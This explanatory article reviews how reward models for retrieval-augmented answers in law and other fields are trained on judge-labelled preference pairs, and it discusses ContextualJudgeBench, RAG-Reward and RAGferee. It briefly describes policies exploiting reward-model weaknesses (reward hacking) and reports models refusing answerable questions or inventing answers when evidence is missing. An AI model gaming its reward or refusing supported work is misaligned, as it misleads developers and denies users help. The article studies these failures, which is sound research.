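# Domain-specific reward models for retrieval-augmented answers, trained on synthetic preference data

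## Retrieved evidence, preference pairs and reward models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model is given a question along with relevant passages retrieved from a collection of documents, and uses them to write an answer. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the model that writes them. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one marked. In law, medicine or defence, the people qualified to judge the answers are scarce and expensive, so developers use language models to write or label the pairs, then train a reward model for the field on them.

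### One question through a RAG system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their method combines the knowledge a language model stores in its parameters during training with an outside collection that the system can search. Facts stored in parameters are hard to update and come without a source, and both drawbacks matter to lawyers. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test set on Canadian case law, describes RAG as a natural fit for legal questions because legal answers should rest on authorities that a reader can inspect and cite.

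*Legal RAG Bench* tests legal RAG systems on 100 questions that Butler and Butler (2026) wrote by hand, such as whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The documents come from the Criminal Charge Book of the Australian state of Victoria, a manual central to the daily work of criminal lawyers there. Butler and Butler split it into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).

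Before any question arrives, an embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It later converts the question in the same way, and the system fetches the passages, perhaps ten, whose lists are closest to the question's. These passages are the context. The system puts them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them alone. For the juror question, one passage gives the court the power to release prospective jurors whom it finds unable to weigh the case without bias. A good answer is therefore no, because the passage allows the court to excuse the juror but does not require it to.

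A retrieval-augmented answer can fail in the search or in the writing. Butler and Butler tried three embedding models. The passage marked as the source of the answer reached the context for 86 of the 100 questions with the best model, but for only 52 and 53 with the other two. The share of correct answers fell from 94.0% with the best embedding model to 76.5% and 74.0% with the others. GPT-5.2 judged correctness against answers written by experts. Swapping the answering model changed the average by less than two points. Isaacus, the company behind the test, makes the winning embedding model. A reward model for answers cannot repair a failed search, but it can favour the right response to one. For the juror question without its passage, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the context lacks the evidence.

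### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and context, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from the Butler questions. One pair uses the juror question. Answer A is the "no" given above, and answer B states that the context is insufficient. A is chosen and B is rejected because the context contains the relevant passage.

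If the passage and everything else on the same topic are removed from the context, an abstention beats any substantive answer, however fluent, under the labelling rule of Franzone and colleagues. A model that read only the question and the answer could not get both cases right, with and without the passage, because its input would be the same in each. RAG therefore needs a contextual reward model, which reads the context and judges the answer against it on criteria such as faithfulness to the passages and legal correctness.

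Getting from pairs to scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden quality r, and the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the model puts the chance that a labeller prefers A at 69%. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label:

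loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With A as the chosen answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had marked B instead, the same scores would give that label a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the label's probability, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one. A wrong label on this pair, which the model already orders correctly, therefore produces more than twice the gradient that the correct label would.

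These formulas depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the training pairs as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The added amount can differ from one question to the next. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a developer who discards every answer below some fixed score, whatever the question, relies on a baseline that the training pairs don't determine.

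The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy is only as informative as the preference labels. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.3% for a reward model trained on RAG answers. The labels came from OpenAI's o3-mini, so the figure measures how well the reward model reproduces o3-mini's choices.

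### Scores, verdicts and implicit rewards

Developers build most reward models by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) describes the common setup, in which the new layer takes the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, and training makes only one pass through the preference pairs because more passes risk overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used this setup with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 35,000 pairs.

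A judge model is an ordinary, unmodified language model with a prompt that contains the question, both answers, the context where there is one, and instructions on how to compare them. It replies in text, often with a short explanation before it names the better answer. Lambert classes judge models as "generative reward models" and reports that they tend to score lower than trained scoring models on tests of reward models. For specialist RAG, the judge model usually labels the pairs once, and a smaller scoring model then learns to reproduce its choices.

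The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection: the answering model writes N answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. Nothing about the answering model changes. Zhang and colleagues went a step further with a procedure called RAFT, in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the top one, and the developers fine-tune the answering model on the winners. Full reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of writing, scoring and adjusting over many batches. In that setting the answering model goes by the name of policy, and the goal of training is to make this quantity as large as possible:

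average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight in the objective. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving its answers.

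Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The quantity above has an exact best solution. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

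Here x is the prompt (for RAG, the question and its context), y is the answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The remaining terms require only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so the developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

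Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 5 and lowered that of answer B by 3, both relative to the reference model. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.3. The gap is again 0.8, so the probability that a labeller prefers A is still 0.69.

A model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model, and Franzone and colleagues use theirs this way. They simplify the scoring by leaving out the reference model and using only the answer's log-probability under the trained model. Summing log-probabilities favours short answers because each extra token lowers the total, so on their own legal test set they use the average per token.

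### From human labels to AI feedback

Preference labels came from people at first. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built something close to a present-day RAG system. A version of GPT-3 searched the web, collected references and wrote several answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences selected among them. A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used people's rankings of model outputs to train InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

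Such results made the method standard, and the number of labels it requires became the obvious constraint. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, delivery might take six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Buyers must book sought-after specialities such as mathematics weeks ahead. The problem is worse in law, where one lawyer spending ten minutes on each pair would need about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, to label the 35,000 pairs that o3-mini labelled for Zhang and colleagues. Even for a final check on their trained policy, Zhang and colleagues had people compare answers to only 50 prompts from each of three datasets, citing the expense.

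Building a dataset without experts can introduce errors that an expert would have noticed at once, and Butler and Butler describe an example. The builders of a test set on Indian law wanted to pair the facts of a case with relevant precedents. Hiring lawyers would have been too expensive and slow, so they automatically counted a precedent as relevant if the lawyers in the case had cited it. Butler and Butler object that courts cite a case for its point of law, which often has nothing to do with its facts. *Donoghue v Stevenson* concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it, but judges all over the world cite it in disputes with entirely different facts.

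AI feedback was meant to improve on crude rules by having a model read both answers and compare them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to make an assistant less harmful without collecting human labels for harm. They had a model write two replies to each provocative prompt. A language model then received both replies as a multiple-choice question and picked the better one according to one of about ten written principles. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The team called the technique reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

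Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and found that they led to comparable performance on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Taking rewards directly from a language model during training, without a reward model, worked even better, but it required running that language model on every answer the policy generated. None of the three tasks requires a professional qualification, so it remains unclear whether a language model can replace a lawyer or physician as a labeller.

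AI feedback has since become routine, but it has not replaced people everywhere. Lambert says the leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy with little bias, and synthetic labels heavily biased with little noise. A tired annotator makes scattered mistakes that tend to average out over thousands of pairs, whereas a judge model that wrongly assesses claims about jurors will probably make the same mistake each time. Lambert also thinks developers rarely need to train their own judge, because the leading models already judge well. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information absent from the public internet, which would presumably include much defence work and tasks that use a law firm's own files.

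### What "human performance" can mean

Developers like to report that a judge model or a reward model matches human performance, and the phrase covers at least three claims.

It may mean that the model agrees with human raters. Human agreement is the share of pairs on which a model and a person prefer the same answer. Zhang and colleagues report 81% agreement between o3-mini and their annotators.

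It may mean that the model agrees with raters as often as raters agree with each other. This is a different standard, and judging the 81% against it requires knowing how often the raters agree. If two lawyers pick the same answer in 75 of 100 pairs, a model that agrees with each of them 75 times does about as well as a third lawyer might, but the same model is a poor substitute if the lawyers agree 95 times.

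Or it may mean that the answers themselves are as good as an expert's. In an early example, people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. The questions came from Reddit users, so the comparison applies to legal advice only by analogy. A system could also meet the other two standards without meeting this one. For example, a judge model could agree with lawyers on every pair even if both answers in each pair were worse than what a lawyer would write.

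Some figures can be mistaken for measures of human performance. In the final check by Zhang and colleagues, people preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's 66% of the time, which is evidence that training improved the policy but does not show how well humans perform. Agreement between several judge models is even further from a measure of human performance, and Franzone and colleagues, who measured it, say that it does not replace validation by legal experts.

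### The argument for the method

A developer who trains a legal reward model on a judge model's labels, and then improves a policy with the scores, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The judge model's preferences track those of competent people. When it marks one of two answers as better, a person who understands the question would usually do the same.
2. The reward model learns those preferences from the pairs, and not some other feature that happens to go along with them, such as the length of the chosen answers.
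3. Both of these hold in the specialist domain. For the juror question the competent people are criminal lawyers, and the answers differ on points that a lay reader could easily miss.
4. Both survive optimisation. They remain true of the answers that a policy writes after selection or training for high scores, which may look quite unlike the answers in the original pairs.

If all four are true, raising the score gives users answers that a competent lawyer would prefer, and the developer doesn't need a lawyer to label thousands of pairs.

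## What makes one answer better than another, given the evidence

Before anyone can mark one answer in a pair as better, they need a rule for what counts as better. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give to end a tenancy. The context contains section 12 of an invented Tenancies Act, which requires 60 days' written notice, or 90 days if the tenant has lived there for more than two years. An answer can succeed or fail on six criteria:

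- Faithfulness: the context supports every claim in the answer. "60 days, or 90 after two years, and the landlord must give a reason" is unfaithful, because section 12 does not mention reasons.
- Correctness: the answer is true, or matches a trusted reference answer, whatever the context says. "60 days, or 90 after two years" is correct as long as section 12 is still in force.
- Completeness: the answer covers everything the question needs. "60 days" is incomplete, and would mislead a tenant of five years.
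- Conciseness: the answer contains nothing beyond that. An answer that gives both periods and then repeats section 12 word for word is complete but not concise.
- Attribution: the answer names the passage behind each claim. "60 days, or 90 after two years (section 21)" gets the rule right and cites the wrong section.
- Appropriate abstention: the answer declines when the context lacks the evidence, and only then. If the search had returned nothing but sections on rent, the right reply would be that the passages do not give the notice period.

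In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a test of how well models rank answers against a context. It covers abstention (which they call refusal), faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Franzone and colleagues adapted this list for law, adding correctness and leaving out conciseness, which they consider often subjective in legal answers. Neither group labels attribution.

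### Faithful but wrong, correct but unsupported

Suppose the legislature changed the notice period to 120 days for everyone last year, and nobody updated the document collection. The answer "60 days, or 90 after two years" is still faithful to the documents but is now wrong. "120 days" is correct, but no passage supports it, so it must have come from the answering model's memory or from a guess. Franzone and colleagues added correctness as a criterion because an answer can follow the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Xu and colleagues treat the context as the gold standard, so their test can't detect an outdated statute.

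It is just as likely that the collection is current and the model's memory is out of date. In October 2026, Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested a similar case in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, using passages altered to contradict real-world facts. Llama-3.3-70B gave the expected answer to 86% of questions with the original passages and 35% with the altered ones. The best of the 39 models reached 54% with the altered passages. A judge model marked the answers.

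When an answer departs from the retrieved passage, a reward model often can't distinguish an error in the answer from an error in the passage, because its input contains a mismatch in both cases. It can learn to reward faithfulness to the passage, but whether faithful answers are also correct depends on how well the collection is maintained.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of faithfulness, which they call pairwise and context-sensitive. Each question comes with two contexts: one contains the evidence, and the other is nearly identical but lacks the key fact. A model passes only if it answers correctly with the first and abstains with the second. There are two ways to fail:

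- over-answering, which means answering without the evidence
- over-abstention, which means abstaining despite having it

A model over-answers when it gives a correct answer from memory that the second context doesn't support. All the models did this to some degree, and in most model families the larger ones did it more.

A model should answer when it has the evidence and abstain when it does not, but testing these two behaviours separately hides much of the problem. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode answered 81% correctly with the evidence and abstained on 43% without it. It did both on the same question only 34% of the time. All but a few of the 39 models answered when they should have abstained more often than they abstained when they should have answered.

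### Three hard cases

Suppose the search returns both the old and the new version of section 12. An answer of 60 days is supported by one passage and contradicted by the other, and so is an answer of 120 days. If faithfulness only requires some support for every claim, both answers count as faithful. A good answer would point out that the passages disagree and use their dates to work out which one applies. That answer is longer, so a labeller who strongly prefers conciseness might mark it down.

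The context may also support only part of an answer. If the tenant also asks whether the rent can rise during the notice period, and no passage covers that, the most useful reply answers the first question and abstains on the second. If answers are labelled as either attempts or abstentions, neither label fits this reply. Franzone and colleagues' labelling rule has the same limit, because it classes each context as a whole as answerable or unanswerable.

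In one ContextualJudgeBench example, the question is how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than Lake Kanasatka, but the context gives no elevations. The rejected answer admits this, then supplies "typical" elevations of 504 and 510 feet and concludes that the difference is about six feet. The chosen answer abstains, so the rejected answer gets no credit for its admission. That seems right if the reader needs to check every figure against the passages, but less obviously right if a flagged estimate would have helped.

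Partial evidence seems to make models more likely to answer. For questions that depend on several facts, Zhang, Peng and colleagues replaced only one. Gemma-4-31B still answered 39% of these questions, compared with 20% of the questions that depend on a single passage.

The last case is a refusal when the passages contain the answer. One question in ContextualJudgeBench asks how to add a line break in an Excel cell on a Mac, and the passages give the keyboard shortcut several times. The rejected answer declines on the grounds that the passages do not discuss macOS versions or custom keyboard settings. A language model wrote it after Xu and colleagues prompted it for a "convincing" refusal that names specific missing information.

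This refusal makes no false claim about Excel. A model that refused every question would never state an unsupported fact, so checking the facts in its answers can't detect the problem. Xu and colleagues describe valid refusals as a form of faithfulness. To judge whether a refusal is valid, the labeller must also check the claim that the context does not contain the answer.

### A strict order or a weighted score

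Once both answers have a verdict on each criterion, the verdicts must be combined into a single preference. Xu and colleagues compare the answers on appropriate abstention, then faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness, and prefer the answer that does better on the first criterion where the two differ. Franzone and colleagues apply the same principle to their legal criteria. The alternative is an overall judgement in which strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another.

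The two rules can rank the same pair differently. Suppose the context is the original section 12. Answer A reads: "The landlord must give 60 days' written notice." Answer B makes five claims: the notice must be in writing, the usual period is 60 days, longer tenancies get 90 days, the threshold is two years, and the landlord must use registered post. The last claim is not in the context.

Take faithfulness as the share of claims that the context supports, and completeness as the share of the two notice periods that the answer gives. A scores 1.0 and 0.5, and B scores 0.8 and 1.0. The strict order picks A, because faithfulness comes first. A weighted score is

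score = w × faithfulness + (1 − w) × completeness

When w is 0.6, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.88, so B ranks higher. A scores higher than B only when w exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

I think most tenants would be better off with B. A tenant of five years who relied on A might move out a month early, while B's mistake about the post is fairly harmless. But if B's fifth claim were instead that the tenant may ignore any notice that gives no reason, B would have the same share of supported claims, and its advice could land the tenant in court. The share doesn't account for how much each claim matters. Franzone and colleagues partly address this by labelling an unsupported main conclusion as worse than an unsupported side remark, though they rank an answer with either one below a fully supported answer.

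When the labels are coarse, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of criteria. With yes-or-no labels on three criteria, weights of 4, 2 and 1 do this exactly, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. A reward model that outputs a single number can therefore represent a strict order. With finer scores, such as a share of claims, no fixed weights can reproduce the order, because a large advantage in completeness can always outweigh a small enough advantage in faithfulness.

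Xu and colleagues checked their order of criteria against human judgements of 411 pairs of summaries. Annotators scored each summary overall and, separately, on each criterion. The summary with the higher overall score was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, more complete in 89% and more concise in 74%. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their order.

Ties inflate the 94%. Factuality was a yes-or-no score, and the two summaries tied on it in 301 of the 411 pairs. In the other 110, one summary was more factual, and the percentages imply that annotators preferred it in about 85, or 77%. If they had put factuality strictly first, they would have preferred it in all 110. So these annotators cared about factuality but sometimes let other qualities outweigh it, which looks more like weighting than a strict order. They were judging summaries, and lawyers reading legal answers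 might be stricter about factuality.

The strict order lets the developer know which criterion decided each pair. The simplest judge prompt in *JudgeBench* (2024), another test set for judge models, asks the model which response it prefers without asking for an explanation, so the developer can't see what weights the model applies.

### ContextualJudgeBench and its two chance levels

Xu and colleagues released ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 preference pairs, in March 2025. It has eight subsets of about 250 pairs each, five on question answering and three on summarisation. Most of the contexts come from Wikipedia, search results, Stack Exchange and news. Medical text makes up 2.5%, and the published breakdown lists no legal text.

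Some pairs come from earlier datasets in which people had rated several answers to the same context. From these, Xu and colleagues picked two answers that differed clearly on one criterion. For other pairs, they had a language model write an answer with a particular flaw or edit a good answer to introduce one. To make an answer less complete, for example, the model removed some of the cited material and padded the rest to a similar length. The benchmark's labels therefore come partly from human judgements and partly from how Xu and colleagues made the pairs.

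A judge model receives each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it picks the preferred answer both times. Random guessing succeeds half the time in each order, so the chance level is 25%. A scoring model rates each answer separately, so order does not matter and the chance level is 50%.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, September 2025) added results for scoring models trained on general preferences. The table shows two of these results alongside the one Xu and colleagues reported for OpenAI-o1, the best model in their comparison. All figures are percentages.

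| Subset | Source of the labels | OpenAI-o1 (chance 25) | Gemma-2-Skywork-27B (chance 50) | Llama-3.1-Skywork-8B (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | Construction | 96.0 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | Construction | 48.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Human ratings and construction | 84.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | Human ratings | 59.2 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
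| Completeness, questions | Human ratings and construction | 48.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | Human ratings | 63.7 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| Conciseness, questions | Human ratings and construction | 15.3 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | Human ratings | 27.0 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Overall | | 55.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

The bottom row puts the Skywork models above o1, but o1 comes out ahead in a fairer comparison, in which Xu and colleagues scored judge models on one order at a time. In the better of its two orders, o1 got 66.2%, against 59.3% for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in their own run. Using the better order favors o1 only slightly.

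Testing each pair in both orders also shows how much the order of the answers affects the verdict. o1 picked the chosen answer in at least one order for 68.3% of pairs and in both for 55.3%, so its verdict changed with the order on 13% of them. OffsetBias-8B, a small model trained as a judge, changed its verdict on about 40%.

Part of o1's difficulty was applying the criteria in strict order. When the prompt named only the criterion that mattered for each subset, its overall score rose to 63.1%, and its score on conciseness in question answering rose from 15.3% to 64.3%. In that subset, the chosen answers averaged 116 tokens and the rejected ones 281, and judge models tend to favour longer answers. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations that six other models gave for their correct verdicts. When they counted only the verdicts that GPT-4o judged to rest on the right criterion,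 accuracy fell by about 20 points on average.

These results come from models of early and mid 2025, including o1, which is now old. In September 2026, Franzone and colleagues published newer results on 373 of the pairs, where chance is 50%. Ordinary open-weight models got between 54% and 62%. They scored answers by summed log-probability, which favours short answers and badly distorts the results on the subsets. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, got 88% on conciseness in question answering and 24% on completeness. The best result was 72.7%, from a Ministral-8B model that Franzone and colleagues had trained on 1,600 other pairs from the same benchmark and on legal pairs. A Skywork scoring model with 8 billion parameters got 2.0% on the unanswerable questions.

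### Why general preference data works against abstention

Llama-3.1-Skywork-8B scored 8.0% on the unanswerable questions, where the refusal is the better answer and guessing would give 50%, so it almost always preferred the wrong answer. It scored 92.8% on the answerable questions, where the refusal is the worse answer. A model that ignored the context and always preferred a substantive answer would score 0% on the first subset and 100% on the second, averaging 50%. Llama-3.1-Skywork-8B averages 50.4%, so its high score on answerable questions is no evidence that it can recognise a needless refusal.

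Coman and colleagues attribute this to training data that lacks examples of good abstentions. Xu and colleagues suspect the same of the data used to train judge models, which seems to be built on the assumption that a response always tries to do what the user asked. In ordinary preference data, the better answer is usually the more informative or more specific one, and an abstention is neither. Any abstention that does appear is probably the unhelpful answer in its pair. The Bradley–Terry loss then falls whenever the model lowers the score of phrases like "the context does not contain", and no pair has the opposite effect. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to check the context before lowering the score.

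The abstentions and the invented answers in the unanswerable subset average 64 and 63 tokens, so length is not the explanation here. Comparing judge models with the models they started from gives better evidence that the training data is the cause. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer for 28.0% of answerable and 43.2% of unanswerable questions. After general judge training, the same model, now called SFRJudge-8B, scored 70.8% on answerable questions and 22.0% on unanswerable ones. The 70-billion-parameter version also improved on answerable questions, from 59.6% to 87.6%, and got worse on unanswerable ones, from 48.0% to 32.4%.

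Answering models may learn a similar habit from a different kind of training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues point to reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and treats an abstention as a wrong one. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and an abstention scores 0, so the model learns to guess.

To learn when abstention is right, a reward model needs some training pairs in which abstention wins because the context lacks the evidence, and others in which it loses because the evidence is there. Coman and colleagues trained scoring models on 4,000 RAG pairs, about a tenth of which had unanswerable questions. The models got between 66% and 83% on the unanswerable subset.

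## Preference labels from a judge model

Most developers of RAG reward models build their preference pairs in three steps, none of which requires an expert. Several language models answer each question from the same context, a judge model labels the answers, and a rule turns the labels into pairs. Developers still have to choose what the judge sees and exactly what it evaluates, and the designs of two systems from 2025 are nearly opposite on both points.

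### RAG-Reward: two answers side by side

Zhang and colleagues took their questions and contexts from three existing datasets. WebGLM has real-world questions, such as why grades of petrol almost always differ in price by ten cents, with passages from the web. Yelp has structured data about restaurants, from which a model writes a description, and XSum has BBC articles to summarise. WebGLM supplied 11,000 of the 35,000 training pairs, so just under a third involve a question answered from retrieved passages. Yelp and XSum supplied 12,000 each, for related tasks in which a model must also stick to a given text.

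Twelve models wrote the answers, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several generations of Llama, and models from the Qwen, InternLM and Mistral families. For each question, Zhang and colleagues drew two models at random and paired their answers. They mixed strong and weak models to get both good and poor answers.

OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the two answers on four criteria, one at a time:

- hallucination, which means adding anything the context doesn't contain, or following memory where memory and context conflict
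- comprehensiveness, which is completeness under another name
- verbosity, the opposite of conciseness
- attribution, for WebGLM only

After these four verdicts, o3-mini named an overall winner. The prompt gave more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness but didn't specify how much. For example, one of the two answers about the notice period gives only the 60 days, while the other gives both periods but adds an unsupported claim about registered post. The first does better on hallucination and the second on comprehensiveness. The prompt doesn't rank these two criteria against each other, so o3-mini has to decide which answer wins.

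The list does not include abstention. When the context lacks the evidence for an answer, o3-mini may rate an abstention lower than an invented answer for being less comprehensive, even though the abstention contains no hallucination.

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues showed o3-mini 1,000 of its earlier comparisons, including its verdicts, and asked it to judge the pairs again. It kept its verdict 97.3% of the time. This measures how rarely o3-mini retracts a choice it can see, which is an easier test than making the same choice twice independently. Swapping the two answers would have been a harder test, since OpenAI's o1 changed its verdict on 13% of the pairs in ContextualJudgeBench when their order changed. The 81% agreement with human annotators comes from a separate check.

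### What the 84.3% measures

The resulting reward model agreed with o3-mini's labels on 84.3% of 1,500 held-out pairs: 87.6% for Yelp, 84.0% for XSum and 81.4% for WebGLM. The training labels also came from o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten existing reward models on the same pairs. The best, UltraRM-13B, reached 75.9%, and the worst, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, reached 68.7%. On WebGLM alone, InternLM-2 7B did best of these, with 72.0%, more than nine points behind the new model. With 1,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

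Some of the new model's lead probably comes from familiarity with o3-mini's labelling. It had trained on 35,000 of o3-mini's choices, between answers written by the same twelve models to the same kinds of prompt as in the test, while the other ten reward models had learned from other labellers. It may also have learned what makes a good RAG answer, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. The two best existing models both learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, which comes from the same company as o3-mini. That may help explain their results, though Zhang and colleagues instead credit UltraRM's strength at judging helpfulness and instruction-following. Human labels on the 1,500 test pairs would help to separate these explanations.

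The answering models are drawn at random, and GPT-4 presumably beats Llama-2 most of the time, so a reward model could also gain accuracy by recognising GPT-4's style without using the context. Zhang and colleagues did not test their reward model with the context removed.

### RAGferee: three labels and a pair rule

Coman and colleagues started from MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search queries, each with ten short web passages. Labels mark which passages contribute to the answer. They discarded the 38% of queries labeled as having no answer present because they considered them too easy as tests of abstention.

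They got harder unanswerable questions from gaps in a second collection of about ten million documents. Each passage comes with a web address, which they used to look for the full page in that collection. If any contributing passage had no matching document, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The context for such a question often still has passages on the right topic but lacks a key one. In the tenancy example, the context would still include the sections on rent and deposits but not section 12.

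Whether a page has a match depends on what the second collection contains, which should have little to do with the question. This helps because if unanswerable questions had their own topics or phrasing, a reward model could learn from the question alone when to favour abstention. But the rule assumes that the remaining passages don't contain the answer. If one does, the pair trains the reward model to favour a needless abstention.

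About 500,000 questions remained, most of them simple. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, corrected their grammar and sorted them by topic, complexity, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. Coman and colleagues then drew a stratified sample of 50,000, filling the rarest combinations first, and rebalanced the set after making the pairs. Questions about simple facts fell from 66% of the 500,000 to 25% of the final pairs, and questions with fast-changing answers rose from 2% to 14%. Health questions fell from 18% to 5%. An even spread suits a general RAG reward model, but a developer in medicine would want a larger share of health questions.

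Fifteen openly licensed models answered the sampled questions. DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer by itself, with a separate prompt for each of three labels.

| Label | What DeepSeek-V3 sees besides the answer | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | The question | Attempted, or missing |
| Eligibility | The question and MS MARCO's reference answer | No issues, minor issues, major issues, or unusable |
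| Factuality | The question and the context | For each sentence: supported, unsupported, contradicted, or no support needed |

"Deflection" means abstention, and "factuality" means faithfulness, since DeepSeek-V3 is prompted to use only the context, except for trivial facts. It must also quote an excerpt for every sentence it marks as supported or contradicted.

For a question with an answer, the chosen response must pass on both eligibility and factuality, and the rejected one fails at least one of them. For a question without an answer, the chosen response is an abstention and the rejected one is an attempted answer. These pairing rules, rather than DeepSeek-V3, determine which response is better. Abstention is appropriate when the document is missing, so DeepSeek-V3 doesn't judge that either. Developers can look up why any response was rejected, which is harder with o3-mini's overall verdicts.

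Coman and colleagues also limited how much the reward model could rely on writing style to recognise which model wrote an answer and predict whether it was chosen. Each time they used a model's answer as the chosen one, they cut that model's weight in the next draw of a chosen answer by 10%, and they did the same for rejected answers. No model supplied more than 7.3% of the chosen answers or 8.7% of the rejected ones.

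The process discards most of its output by design. Fifteen answers to each of 50,000 questions would come to 750,000, and Coman and colleagues kept 5,000 pairs, with 4,000 for training and 500 each for development and testing. Labelling took 256 GPU-hours, while training a reward model took between three and eight.

Two pairs printed in the paper show errors that the labeling missed. In one, the question asks how Oprah Winfrey built schools. The chosen answer copies three passages almost word for word and never explains how she built them. The rejected answer is readable but gives a founding date and a location that the passages don't mention. Copied sentences are bound to pass a check for support in the context, so the eligibility label should have been used to rule out the chosen answer.

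The other question asks where the body gets its air. The chosen answer opens with several paragraphs of a model's reasoning. The rejected answer is short and clean, but it probably lost because a sentence about what the diaphragm does goes beyond the passages. The labelling prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to ignore any reasoning and judge only the final answer. The printed pair still includes the reasoning, so a reward model trained on pairs like this would read text that the judge was told to ignore.

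### What 4,000 pairs achieve

Coman and colleagues trained four reward models on their preference pairs and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, which mixes human and constructed labels. The two Qwen-2.5 models scored 70.0% (7 billion parameters) and 72.2% (14 billion), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) scored 74.5%, and Mistral-Small (24 billion) scored 75.2%. The best general reward model in the comparison, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%.

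The eight subsets are nearly equal in size, so Mistral-Small's 15.5-point lead can be broken down by subset. Unanswerable questions account for 7.3 points, almost half, and conciseness in question answering for another 4.1. On completeness, Mistral-Small barely leads Skywork for questions (65.6% against 64.4%) and trails it for summaries (65.3% against 69.7%). This may be because the pair rule matches acceptable answers with unacceptable ones and never pairs two acceptable answers where one is more complete.

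The gain on conciseness is odd, because no label covers length. Longer answers may be rejected more often because they have more sentences that could lack support and so fail the factuality check more often.

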